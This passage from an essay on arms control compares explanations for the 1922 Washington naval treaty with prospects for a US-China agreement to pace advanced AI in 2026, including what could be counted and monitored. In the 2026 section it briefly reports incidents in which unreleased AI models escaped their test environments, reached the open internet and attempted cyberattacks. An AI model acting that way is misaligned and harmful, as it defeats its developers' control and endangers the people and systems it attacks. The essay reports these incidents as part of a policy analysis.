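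Roger Dingman, whose *Power in the Pacific* (1976) examines how politics in the three countries produced the treaty, concluded that the United States chose its proposal "primarily for domestic political reasons". Maurer agrees, and compares Hughes's offer with President Reagan's "zero option" of November 1981, which would have abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. In his view, either offer would have helped to justify more weapons if the other side had refused it. Both led to treaties, Reagan's after six years.

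Berkowitz and Dingman both emphasise domestic politics, but Berkowitz argues that reluctant legislatures made the treaty unnecessary, while Dingman argues that a reluctant legislature gave an administration reason to offer deeper cuts than its own navy wanted. If Dingman is right, American politics explains why the cuts were so deep, and a president with a more obedient Congress might have offered much smaller ones.

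Harding's private threat is useful evidence because he did not make it to Britain or Japan, so he had no reason to bluff. But he needed money from Congress to build ships. A foreign refusal might have changed enough votes to restart the programme, or it might only have led to a slower and smaller one. Congress authorised cruisers after the Geneva conference failed, which suggests that Harding's calculation was reasonable, though a cruiser cost much less than a battleship.

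Maurer notes that, according to modern arms control theory, governments scrap old weapons and protect promising new ones. In the 1922 treaty, they largely did the reverse. New ships made up 57 per cent of the tonnage on Hughes's list of ships to scrap, and the navies kept battleships designed before or during the war. Many admirals disliked this because they wanted ships designed using the lessons of recent fighting.

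### Goldman, expectations and the political settlement

Institutionalists believe rules can change how states behave even when their relative power stays the same. A government that does not know what its rival will build has to prepare for the worst, and its preparations alarm the rival. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. A treaty gives each side a reliable forecast of the other's fleet, so both can build less without taking a greater risk.

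Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) connects the success of the naval limits with the political settlement that accompanied them. On this view, the powers could accept the ratio because they had also agreed on how to treat China and one another's island possessions. Maurer thinks an overall settlement required three things: an understanding with Japan about China, a replacement for the Anglo-Japanese Alliance that did not threaten the United States, and restraint of the naval rivalry between Japan and the United States. He thinks Japan made concessions on all three.

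The later conferences allow a rough test of Goldman's explanation, which fits the collapse of the system better than it fits the difference between Geneva and London. Delegates at Geneva in 1927 and London in 1930 both discussed ships without political terms, but only those at London reached agreement. The Washington political treaties were in force both times, so a political settlement may have been necessary for agreement but was clearly not sufficient. By the conference of 1935-36, Japan had taken Manchuria and broken the Nine-Power Treaty, and it walked out.

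The General Board's ten-year policy and the Vinson-Trammell Act are good evidence that the treaty rules changed naval planning. Maurer argues that by the 1930s the most useful thing arms control could do was rally the British and American public behind more building, because the limits gave people a standard for judging their own fleets.

The rules had much less effect on what officers thought about their enemies. In its defence policy of 1923, when the treaty was barely a year old, Japan predicted a clash with the United States. Institutionalists can reply that a treaty need not change anyone's opinion of a rival as long as it makes the rival's fleet predictable. The treaty did this for capital ships until the end of 1936. Japan also stayed within its total for five years after invading Manchuria, which suggests that the naval rules themselves restrained it to some extent. But the treaty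 bound Japan only until the end of 1936, and its naval leaders could wait for a lawful exit.

### Maiolo and the shared beliefs of admirals

The historian Joseph Maiolo offers a third explanation. He thinks the limits were workable because senior naval officers shared interests and broadly agreed on what sea power was and how a future naval war would go. In his view, Cold War political scientists and naval historians both missed this.

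These officers were nationalists rather than idealists, and many were sceptical of the League of Nations or hostile to it. But they shared a professional understanding of naval war, which let them bargain. A ratio of capital ships makes sense only if all parties accept that capital ships decide wars at sea, as Hughes's advisers, Beatty and both Katos did. The matching American and Japanese studies of a Pacific war are another example of this shared understanding.

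Maiolo's explanation helps explain the failure of the 1927 Geneva conference, which budgets and visibility do not. The British and American navies wanted cruisers for different purposes and had no common measure for comparing them, so formal equality did not settle their dispute.

Shared beliefs could also make a bargain harder. American and Japanese officers both thought that the difference between 60 and 70 per cent might decide a war, so neither side could treat it as a detail. If one navy had relied on submarines and the other on battleships, each might have conceded what the other wanted without giving up much that it valued itself.

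The admirals did not propose the cuts either, and many opposed them. Common doctrine explains why the powers could understand Hughes's plan and write it down in tons and inches, but civilians had to decide to accept it.

The British Admiralty still saw some value in the rules after Japan had left. In late August 1939 its officials considered whether Britain could keep parts of the system if war with Germany came. Some thought this would be useful, but the officials concluded that too little would survive, and Britain formally denounced the remaining treaties in September. That they considered keeping any of it suggests they saw the limits as more than a restriction forced on them.

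### Coe and Vaynman on monitoring

None of these explanations accounts for why the powers limited ships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries seldom agree to limit arms when both sides should prefer a deal to an arms race that costs them money and often leaves them in the same relative position. The usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a country can remove that fear by letting inspectors in but often refuses.

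Coe and Vaynman argue that arms inspectors may learn too much. A deal needs enough monitoring that cheating is not worthwhile, but not so much that the monitoring country would do better to exploit what it has learned than to comply. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

In the model, country A monitors country B, which might arm. The two divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in each period, and each values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Building in secret costs B an amount k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. A detects the attempt with probability τ. Let S be the total amount that the two countries save by avoiding an arms race, and G the amount that B gains by arming successfully instead of being caught. B will comply if:

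δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance A finds out. The model assumes that A always notices once B has finished arming, which is why λ also appears on the left.

These numbers are invented. With δ at 0.9, the issues are worth 10 over time. An arms race would leave A with 5 and B with 4, so S is 1. Successful arming would be worth 7 to B, so G is 3. With λ at 0.3 and k at 0.2, B's expected gain from cheating is 0.61. A must detect at least 54 per cent of attempts to deter B.

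If A's spies detect 90 per cent of B's attempts to cheat, as they might with battleships, the two can make a deal without inspectors. If they detect only 20 per cent, as they might with aircraft, B would cheat, so A will not sign. Inspections could raise detection to 80 per cent but also improve A's position in an arms race at B's expense.

| Weapon and monitoring | Chance of detection | Chance needed | A's value in an arms race | Result |
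|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, spies only | 90% | 54% | 5.0 | Deal |
| Aircraft, spies only | 20% | 54% | 5.0 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Aircraft, inspections that reveal little | 80% | 63% | 5.2 | Deal |
| Aircraft, inspections that reveal weaknesses | 80% | 75% | 5.5 | No deal, because A would exploit them |

In the last row, the inspectors catch enough cheating, but the deal still fails. A deal must give each side at least as much as it could get by walking away. B could get 4.21 by shutting out the inspectors and arming openly. A could get up to 5.95 by taking its share now and starting an arms race next period with what it has learned. Together these come to 10.16, more than the 10 available to divide. When the inspectors reveal little, the total is 9.89 and a deal is possible.

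In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two countries could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because monitoring could be as thorough as they liked. The obstacle to agreement is the other information that inspectors collect.

### Ships, aircraft and the "bareness of the cupboard"

Coe and Vaynman find support for both halves of their argument in British records. In 1932 the Admiralty wrote that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage but would readily detect a large one. A French delegate at Washington had observed that it was difficult to lay a keel without the world knowing. Coe and Vaynman also cite Goldman's point that espionage and press reports were enough to monitor capital ships. Battleships also took years to build, so the other powers would have had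 time to respond.

Aircraft and armies were harder to limit than warships. The American government ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained reserves. Inspection could have overcome these problems. Allied officers supervised German disarmament closely after 1919, and both the British and the French thought this had worked.

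Britain would not accept such supervision itself. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The following year the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that inspection would make France stop trusting Britain's promise, made at Locarno in 1925, to help it against a German attack. The United States feared that inspectors would show Japan how weakly the Philippines were defended.

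These documents are the best direct evidence for any of the theories, because in them officials gave the reason that the theory requires. But they come mainly from 1932 and 1933 and concern a general disarmament conference. At Washington in 1921, the delegates dropped land forces early, and the American government had recognised from the outset that limiting them would be difficult if not impossible. Fear of inspection therefore explains the failure of the later conference better than the failure to limit land forces at Washington.

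The theory also does not easily explain changes over time. Cruisers were about as easy to count in 1927 as in 1930, yet the powers agreed to limit them only in 1930. Ships had not become harder to see by 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. Coe and Vaynman attribute the end of the treaties to political changes in Germany and Japan, which lie outside their model. The Admiralty was also overconfident about guns, since Japan hid the power of the *Yamato* class, although it did so after the limits had expired and when foreigners had fewer chances to look.

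### Vaynman and Volpe on military and civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies create these problems. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is "dual use" barely helps predict whether governments can limit it. They measure distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, judging by its appearance, how a country develops and deploys it, and how fast a factory or owner could convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology tends to expose other secrets.

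They applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the best prospects for limits | Warships: limits that rely on spies or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, satellites: almost no limits |

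Vaynman and Volpe use the treaties of 1922 and 1930 to illustrate their account of warships. Foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship because it had heavy armour and large guns, and because shipyards built it by a different process from merchant ships. But inspectors in a shipyard might have learned about many other vessels, so the powers had good reason to leave inspection out of the treaties.

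The line between warships and merchant ships was less clear for smaller vessels. Article XIV of the Washington Treaty barred governments from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except that they could strengthen decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. The negotiators evidently expected some conversion and tried to keep the converted ships too lightly armed to matter to a battle fleet.

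Aircraft are a harder case for the framework. Vaynman and Volpe class military aircraft with warships as easy to distinguish from civilian versions, whereas Coe and Vaynman explain the lack of air limits between the wars by the difficulty of telling military and civilian aircraft apart. Both can be right, because aircraft changed. In 1921 an air force could turn some commercial aircraft into bombers fairly easily. The aircraft agreements that Vaynman and Volpe describe date from the Korean armistice of 1953 onwards, when a jet fighter looked nothing like an airliner. A technology can therefore become easier or harder to limit as it develops, and a government's judgement about whether it can be limited may be wrong ten years later.

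### Why the naval treaties cannot settle the dispute

The observations below favour different theories.

| Observation | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Talks failed in 1919 and succeeded in 1922, though governments wanted savings both times | Maurer, Dingman | Berkowitz |
| The three navies expected to go on building under any agreement | Maurer | Berkowitz |
| Britain and the United States stayed below their quotas for smaller warships after 1930 | Berkowitz | The view that the quotas themselves held down building |
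| The powers limited warships but not aircraft or armies | Coe and Vaynman | Goldman, Maiolo (neither explains the difference) |
| The Geneva conference failed over cruisers, which spies could count | Maiolo | Coe and Vaynman |
| Japan gave notice three years after invading Manchuria | Goldman, Gray | Coe and Vaynman |

Berkowitz's strong claim, that the treaty was irrelevant, is the least plausible of these theories. It assumes that three governments would each have abandoned most of their new battleships without knowing what the others would do. A weaker version is still plausible, in which legislatures would have cancelled or delayed many of the ships without the treaty, but the treaty made the cuts deeper and more certain.

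The other explanations are hard to rank because so many favourable conditions coincided in 1921. Money was short, battleships were easy to see, the officers shared a doctrine, and Japan was willing to compromise over China. There were only five main attempts at naval limitation between 1919 and 1936, about as many as there are theories. Nor were the attempts independent tests, because the delegates in London worked from the Washington ratios and many of them remembered the quarrel at Geneva.

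Comparing more cases helps with some of this. Coe and Vaynman also examine Iraq after 1990 and the Cold War, and find that officials in both cases weighed the same trade-off between transparency and security. But we learn more from these comparisons about monitoring than about Hughes's diplomacy or the settlement in China. To separate the effect of visibility from that of the political settlement, historians would need a conference held when ships were still easy to count but the settlement had collapsed. The conference of 1935-36 comes closest, but by then Osumi had also removed the Japanese officers who supported limitation, so the quarrel over China was not the only thing that had changed.

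## The conditions of 1921 set beside those of AI in 2026

When Hughes made his offer in 1921, governments were short of money, spies could count battleships, and ministers in Britain and Japan expected to lose a building race against the United States. Anyone proposing a similar bargain on AI in late 2026 would have only some of these advantages.

### The argument over slowing down

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein note in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the calls followed several incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

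Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his proposal on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that it had three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The second required its competitors to take part, and the third would achieve little without China. Employees of AI companies also argued for a slower pace in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

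In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI, which the government calls "super intelligence". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management.

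The American and Chinese governments had nevertheless held a first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the dialogue. The White House announced the results on 25 September, and China's State Council did so a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the Americans wrote "SI" where the Chinese wrote "AI". The governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither statement mentioned a limit on development.

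Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the second round of talks. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Even those talks would cover only safety duties, which fall some way short of a limit on what anyone may build.

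Trump and Xi Jinping came closer to a limit when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement the next day that both had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement. In the account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control".

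On the first day of his conference, Hughes named the ships he wanted to scrap, and the powers signed a treaty less than three months later. After two months of the AI dialogue, neither government had publicly suggested what to count.

### How many parties have to agree

The 1922 treaty depended on three governments, because the American, British and Japanese navies had most of the world's modern capital ships and no other country could have built a fleet to match theirs during the ten-year building holiday. France and Italy also signed, but their fleets were smaller.

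An AI agreement might need only two governments, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Each government would then have to make several competing firms comply. It would also have to deal with open-weight developers, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to download and run. These developers are a few months behind the leading firms, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it.

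That gap limits how long the leading firms could stop by themselves. Suppose the open-weight developers are six months behind, and the leaders stop for a year while everyone else keeps improving at the old rate. The followers would catch up after six months and end the year six months ahead. If they depend on learning from the leaders' new models, they might progress more slowly, and the leaders could pause for longer. Even so, the pause would be far shorter than a ten-year building holiday.

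China would also have to restrain open-source AI, which it is promoting. According to The Daily Jagran, Xi urged other countries in July to take up open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. He presents open models partly as an alternative to expensive Western systems, so a deal that restricted them would somewhat weaken his standing with the countries he is courting.

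Other countries matter because they host data centres. On 16 November the American government tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad. The news aggregator Head Topics reports in *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* that suppliers now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would need similar rules for these countries, or developers could move their work there.

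This condition carries over in part. Fewer governments have to agree than in 1921, but they would have to control many more organisations.

### What outsiders can see

A battleship was hard to hide because it stood on a slipway for years, and its guns and armour made its purpose obvious. A large data centre also needs land, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity, so foreign governments can find it and estimate how many chips it could run.

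Observers outside a data center cannot tell what its chips are doing. The same building might be training a more powerful model one month and answering customers' questions the next. Everyone knew which navy a battleship belonged to, but a data center's location doesn't identify its user, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia.

Outsiders would also have less time to react. The *North Carolina* took about three and a half years to build. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed on average, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. These numbers are illustrative, and the cluster would take much longer to build. But once it existed, a government could break an agreement and finish the run before its rival worked out what was happening.

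Inspectors inside the data centre could fill this gap, but they might also learn how a company trains its models. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of exposure makes governments refuse inspection. The powers of 1922 avoided this problem because they could do without inspectors.

Visibility carries over in part, because a government can count a rival's large data centres but cannot see how the rival uses them.

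### Money

In 1921 governments wanted to spend less, and were already cutting their naval budgets before they signed the treaty. Spending on AI, by contrast, is rising. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Much of this is for data centres.

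The spending also differs. A battleship earned nothing, and taxpayers had to pay its crew for twenty years or more, so Hughes's offer to stop building promised finance ministers a saving. Companies build data centres because they expect to sell what the chips produce, so a cap on AI would cost investors some of their expected profits and governments some of their tax revenue.

Companies might still welcome relief from a race that none of them can leave on its own. Kato Tomosaburo accepted a smaller fleet partly because Japan could not afford to compete, and a firm worried about its own spending could reason the same way. The calls of September 2026 are some evidence that company leaders want a way to slow down together, but not that they want to spend less, since a firm that slows down can keep buying chips to serve its existing models.

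Maurer thought that another year's work would have made the half-finished American battleships much harder to scrap, and his point partly applies to AI. Each year of heavy investment gives more shareholders and lenders a reason to oppose a limit. But a limit on training would not require anyone to demolish a data centre, because its owner could use the chips for other work. Stopping would therefore be less wasteful than it was for a navy, which could do very little with an unfinished battleship.

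The financial pressure to limit navies in 1921 has no counterpart in AI in 2026. Similar pressure could develop if investors lost confidence in AI, as the slump of 1920-21 turned British newspapers against naval spending within about a year.

### Public opinion

In the United States, pressure for the naval conference came from outside the administration. Senator William Borah of Idaho championed a resolution asking President Harding to invite Britain and Japan to negotiate large cuts in naval building. Maurer and Maurer write that he forced Harding to act. In Britain, the newspaper owners Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere attacked warship construction as a waste of money.

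In November 2026, the nearest American equivalent to Borah's campaign is much weaker. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, reposted it. According to VOA, she wrote that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027.

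Borah had two advantages over Ansari. He asked the President to send invitations, which the President could do at once. Congress also paid for the navy, so it could shrink the fleet by withholding money, whatever the President wanted. Private companies pay for most AI development, so Congress would have to pass a law to slow it, probably over Trump's objections. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, but voters had many reasons for that, and it would be wrong to treat the result as a vote for slower AI.

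Pressure on the Chinese government is harder to find. Maurer and Maurer argue that China has no free press to question its nuclear build-up and no public movement to restrain it. The same censorship applies to AI, although Caixin was able to publish an article on what AI developers should have to do before release. The government may find such an argument useful without feeling any need to act on it.

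The contrast with 1921 should not be overstated, because Japan's decision was due less to voters than to Kato, who overruled his own officers. Xi has more personal authority than Kato had and could accept a limit without any public campaign for one, but he would have to want it for his own reasons.

The public pressure for restraint that existed in 1921 is partly present in the United States in 2026. Politicians and people inside the industry are calling for it but have not yet forced the President to act. China has no comparable pressure.

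### Civilian value

Only navies needed battleships. By contrast, Trump and Xi disagree about regulating AI, but both regard it as a source of wealth that their people, or developing countries, should not go without. Trump called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and credited it with spreading prosperity. Xi has warned that unequal access to it could create "new historical injustices".

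A government limiting AI would therefore have to give up its benefits along with its dangers, or separate the two, which is hard because the same model can write software for a hospital or search a foreign network for weaknesses. In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, such models would belong with drones and cyber weapons, which states have almost never limited.

The agreement announced after Shenzhen is meant to separate AI's benefits from its dangers by restricting one military use. Civilians would lose nothing if generals had to keep a person involved in major operations. But other countries can hardly observe this use, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

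Its meaning is also unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, officers under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A person would then be involved in name only. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

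The delegates at Washington could limit a weapon that was easy to see and had no civilian use, a condition that does not hold for AI. The parts of AI that governments could most easily give up, such as automatic decisions to attack, are among the hardest to check. Large training runs are somewhat easier to detect, but they produce the models that businesses want.

### State and private ownership

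Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen unfinished ships because they belonged to his government, which could cancel the contracts if it paid the builders for work already done. The British Cabinet and the Japanese government were in the same position.

The American government does not own the leading AI models or most of the data centres that train them. To keep a promise to China, it would need a law, a licensing system or voluntary commitments from the companies. It has been more willing to restrict foreigners than its own firms. The November chip rule limits Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries and exempts suppliers headquartered in the United States.

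Private owners could prove more cooperative than the admirals were. Beatty and the American General Board wanted to keep building in 1921, whereas the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have asked for a slower pace. But unlike the General Board, which had no rival navy at home, these firms compete for customers and investors, and each would lose by slowing down while the others continued. This is presumably why Amodei put coordination across the industry before global cooperation, and why a company's support for a slower pace is a poor guide to what it would do alone.

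China's government has more direct power over its companies than the US government has over American ones, although Chinese companies also own much of the technology and compete with one another. Beijing could probably carry out an agreement faster than Washington. That difference may be an obstacle, since each side would wonder whether the other could or would control its firms.

State ownership does not carry over. Legislation could give both governments the power to keep an agreement, but in 1921 they already had it.

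### What each side expects if talks fail

British and Japanese leaders accepted Hughes's terms partly because they expected to do worse without them. Austen Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought the United States would "outstrip us in the race", and Kato had told the Diet that Japan could not compete.

In 2026 neither the United States nor China seems to think it would lose an AI race. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also reported that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, while it tried to build its own. Bessent was defending his government's policy, so he had reason to describe China as weak. Even if he is right about chips, Chinese leaders may believe they can catch up, or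 that good models trained on fewer chips are enough for their purposes.

Salib and Simon Goldstein start from this problem. They argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Washington's clearest means of throttling is its control over advanced chips and the data centres that rent them out.

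The naval treaties partly support the first half of the argument. Japan accepted an inferior position in 1922, so a rising power will not always refuse one. It accepted because an unrestricted race looked worse and Article XIX made its home waters safer. The treaty was also not permanent, and Japan left at the first opportunity. A deal that permanently fixed China's place would be harder to win support for than the one Kato signed, which lost its supporters in the Japanese navy within twelve years.

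The second half of the argument, about leverage, fits 1921 less neatly.

| | United States in 1921 | United States in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered to give up | 15 new capital ships and 15 old ones | No part of its AI development |
| Could do if refused | Finish the 1916 programme and build more | Tighten limits on chips and rented computing power |
| Asked of its rivals | Smaller fleets and a building holiday | An exchange of views and an alert channel |
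| Rivals' prospects in a race | Britain and Japan expected to fall behind | China is developing its own chips |
| What rivals could withhold | Little that American shipyards needed | Minerals used in semiconductors |

Hughes combined a threat with a large sacrifice. The United States was building more ships than any other country, and Harding was privately ready to race if the talks failed. But Hughes also proposed that the United States account for 45 per cent of the tonnage to be scrapped, more than Britain or Japan. Maurer and Maurer argue that the prospect of American shipbuilding pushed Britain and Japan to settle. Both would have had less reason to settle if Hughes had offered nothing in return.

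The two threats also work differently. In 1921 the United States threatened to build more ships, not to cut off the steel Japan needed for its own. Economic pressure stayed in the background, in British fears about war debts and Japan's need for American loans. The closest precedent for deliberately restricting a rival's supplies is the oil embargo of 1941. Japan set a deadline for war six weeks after the United States froze its assets.

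That precedent is a reason for caution, but restricting chips would differ from the oil embargo in two ways. Japan's existing fleet ran on oil, so the embargo forced Japan to choose quickly. A shortage of American chips would slow China's progress, but its existing computers would keep running. The United States also wanted Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina, a much larger demand than a limit on training models. A threat to restrict chips is more likely to work if China can avoid the restriction by accepting a limit that also binds the United States.

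China can restrict supplies in return. It has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Manufacturers need these materials for semiconductors and defence systems. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, told VOA that China had kept its general export licensing system. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond.

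More seriously, Washington has not tied its chip limits to any request for pacing. Head Topics reports that Trump suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones existed. If he did, China would get the chips without accepting any restraint. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Leverage could produce a deal only if the United States also wanted a limit on its own companies, and Trump has said he does not want one.

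The AI dialogue at least takes place within the trade talks, so negotiators could exchange chips for restraint on AI if their leaders told them to. But George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want results from something easy.

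In 1921 governments expected to fail in a naval race, but they do not expect to fail in an AI race in 2026. The United States has some ways to make China less confident about a race, but it is using them to stay ahead.

### Whether 1921 is the right year for comparison

Writing about nuclear weapons in 2023, Maurer and Maurer argued that the hopeful comparison with the years before the Washington Conference was misleading, and that the 1930s were a much better match for the present. In their account, Hughes succeeded because politics in all three countries pushed governments towards talks and because Britain and Japan feared American power. China and Russia showed no such fear in 2023. China was hiding its nuclear plans, as Japan had hidden the details of its new battleships, and wanted to come close to American numbers before considering limits. Russia's war in Ukraine ruled out an agreement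 with Moscow.

Part of this applies to AI. If China expects to close the gap with the United States, it has a reason to avoid an agreement that would freeze it behind, just as it has with missiles. Public pressure on Beijing is lacking in both cases. The dispute over chips also resembles the quarrels of the 1930s more than the mood of 1921, when Japan was willing to make concessions over China to get an agreement.

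The parallel with the 1930s is weaker on the question of which power refuses limits. In 1934 Japan, the challenger, rejected the naval treaties while the United States tried to save them. In November 2026 the American President told an international summit that he would not let anyone control the technology, while Xi called for more cooperation. Xi risked little by saying this, and he has not offered a ceiling on Chinese development. Still, a reader guided by the 1930s would expect the main resistance to come from Beijing and would miss how much comes from Washington.

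Negotiators today also have a motive that Hughes lacked, which is the risk of losing control of the technology itself. The incidents that preceded the September calls involved models escaping the control of the companies that built them, and such an escape could harm even a country that was winning the race. Bessent has spoken of guarding against shared risks, and Xi of keeping AI under human control. If both governments came to believe that the danger was serious, they could have reason to agree even without the shortage of money that helped in 1921.

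That shared danger also complicates the advice that Maurer and Maurer draw from the naval treaties. They recommend building up American nuclear, conventional, space, cyber and AI capabilities to deter war and make rivals more likely to negotiate. Building warships was a fairly safe way to gain leverage. Harding could threaten to finish the battle cruisers, and Hughes could then give most of them up. A government that builds more powerful AI to strengthen its position risks an accident while it is still bargaining. It also cannot fully give up the capability afterwards, because its researchers will still know how they built it.

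## Tonnage and training compute as things to count

No government can count naval power or dangerous AI directly, so a treaty has to limit a proxy that can be counted. A numerical limit also leaves the parties less to argue about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for the numerical limits in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons because they wanted to hinder the development of bigger warheads.

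A countable proxy, such as tonnage or training compute, is useful only while more of it means more of the power it represents. Even if everyone complies with the treaty, that link weakens when engineers get more out of each unit or when spending shifts to something the treaty does not count.

### The treaty ton

Standard displacement excluded a ship's fuel and reserve boiler water but included the crew's fresh water, according to the treaty text in parliamentary papers held by the National Library of New Zealand. No ship ever sailed in that condition. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog about warships, calls the definition a compromise that put American and Italian ships on a more even footing.

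Some navies needed more fuel than others, so a tonnage limit that included fuel would have put them at a disadvantage. Suppose two cruisers may each weigh 10,000 tons. The American ship needs 3,000 tons of fuel and boiler water to cross the Pacific, and the Italian ship needs 1,500 tons to work in the Mediterranean. (These amounts are invented.) If the limit included fuel and water, the Americans would have 7,000 tons left for the hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italians would have 8,500, or 21 per cent more. If it left them out, both navies would have 10,000 tons. The American ship would still be slightly weaker, because it would need a bigger hull to hold the extra fuel. If that took 300 tons, the Italian advantage would be 3 per cent.

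With full tanks, these two ships would weigh 13,000 and 11,500 tons, yet the treaty would count them as equal. Standard displacement ignored how far a ship could travel, which mattered greatly in planning a Pacific war. The powers were satisfied enough with the definition to apply it to all surface warships in 1930 and keep it in 1936, as the treaty texts on NavWeaps show. Submarines had a separate definition, which left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water as well as fuel.

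The simplest way to evade the tonnage limit was to build an overweight ship. Naval Gazing calls Japan's *Mogami* class of cruisers probably the worst breach. But navies could also change how much fighting power they got from each ton without breaking any rule.

### Cruisers, rebuilt battleships and aircraft

The Washington Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. *Warships After Washington* (Pen and Sword Books) says the ban on new battleships "threw greater emphasis on large cruisers". Hedley Bull, quoted in Gray's *The Urge to Compete* (1974), found that within two years of the treaty all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum size.

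The eleven large cruisers that Britain completed between 1927 and 1930 came to 110,000 tons, 64 per cent of the tonnage of the four battle cruisers it had cancelled. That is an upper limit on how much building the treaty diverted into cruisers, because Britain needed cruisers anyway. These cruisers could not do a battleship's job, since their 8-inch guns were a poor weapon against a battleship's armour. The shift to cruisers cost money and led to the quarrel at Geneva, but it left the limits on the battle fleets largely intact.

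Navies could also lawfully gain strength by rebuilding old battleships. They could add 3,000 tons of protection to each ship, but the Foreign Office's text of the treaty barred changes to the side armour and to the number, calibre or general mounting of the main guns. France and Italy could improve both armour and guns within the 3,000 tons, and Britain could finish work it had begun on the *Renown*.

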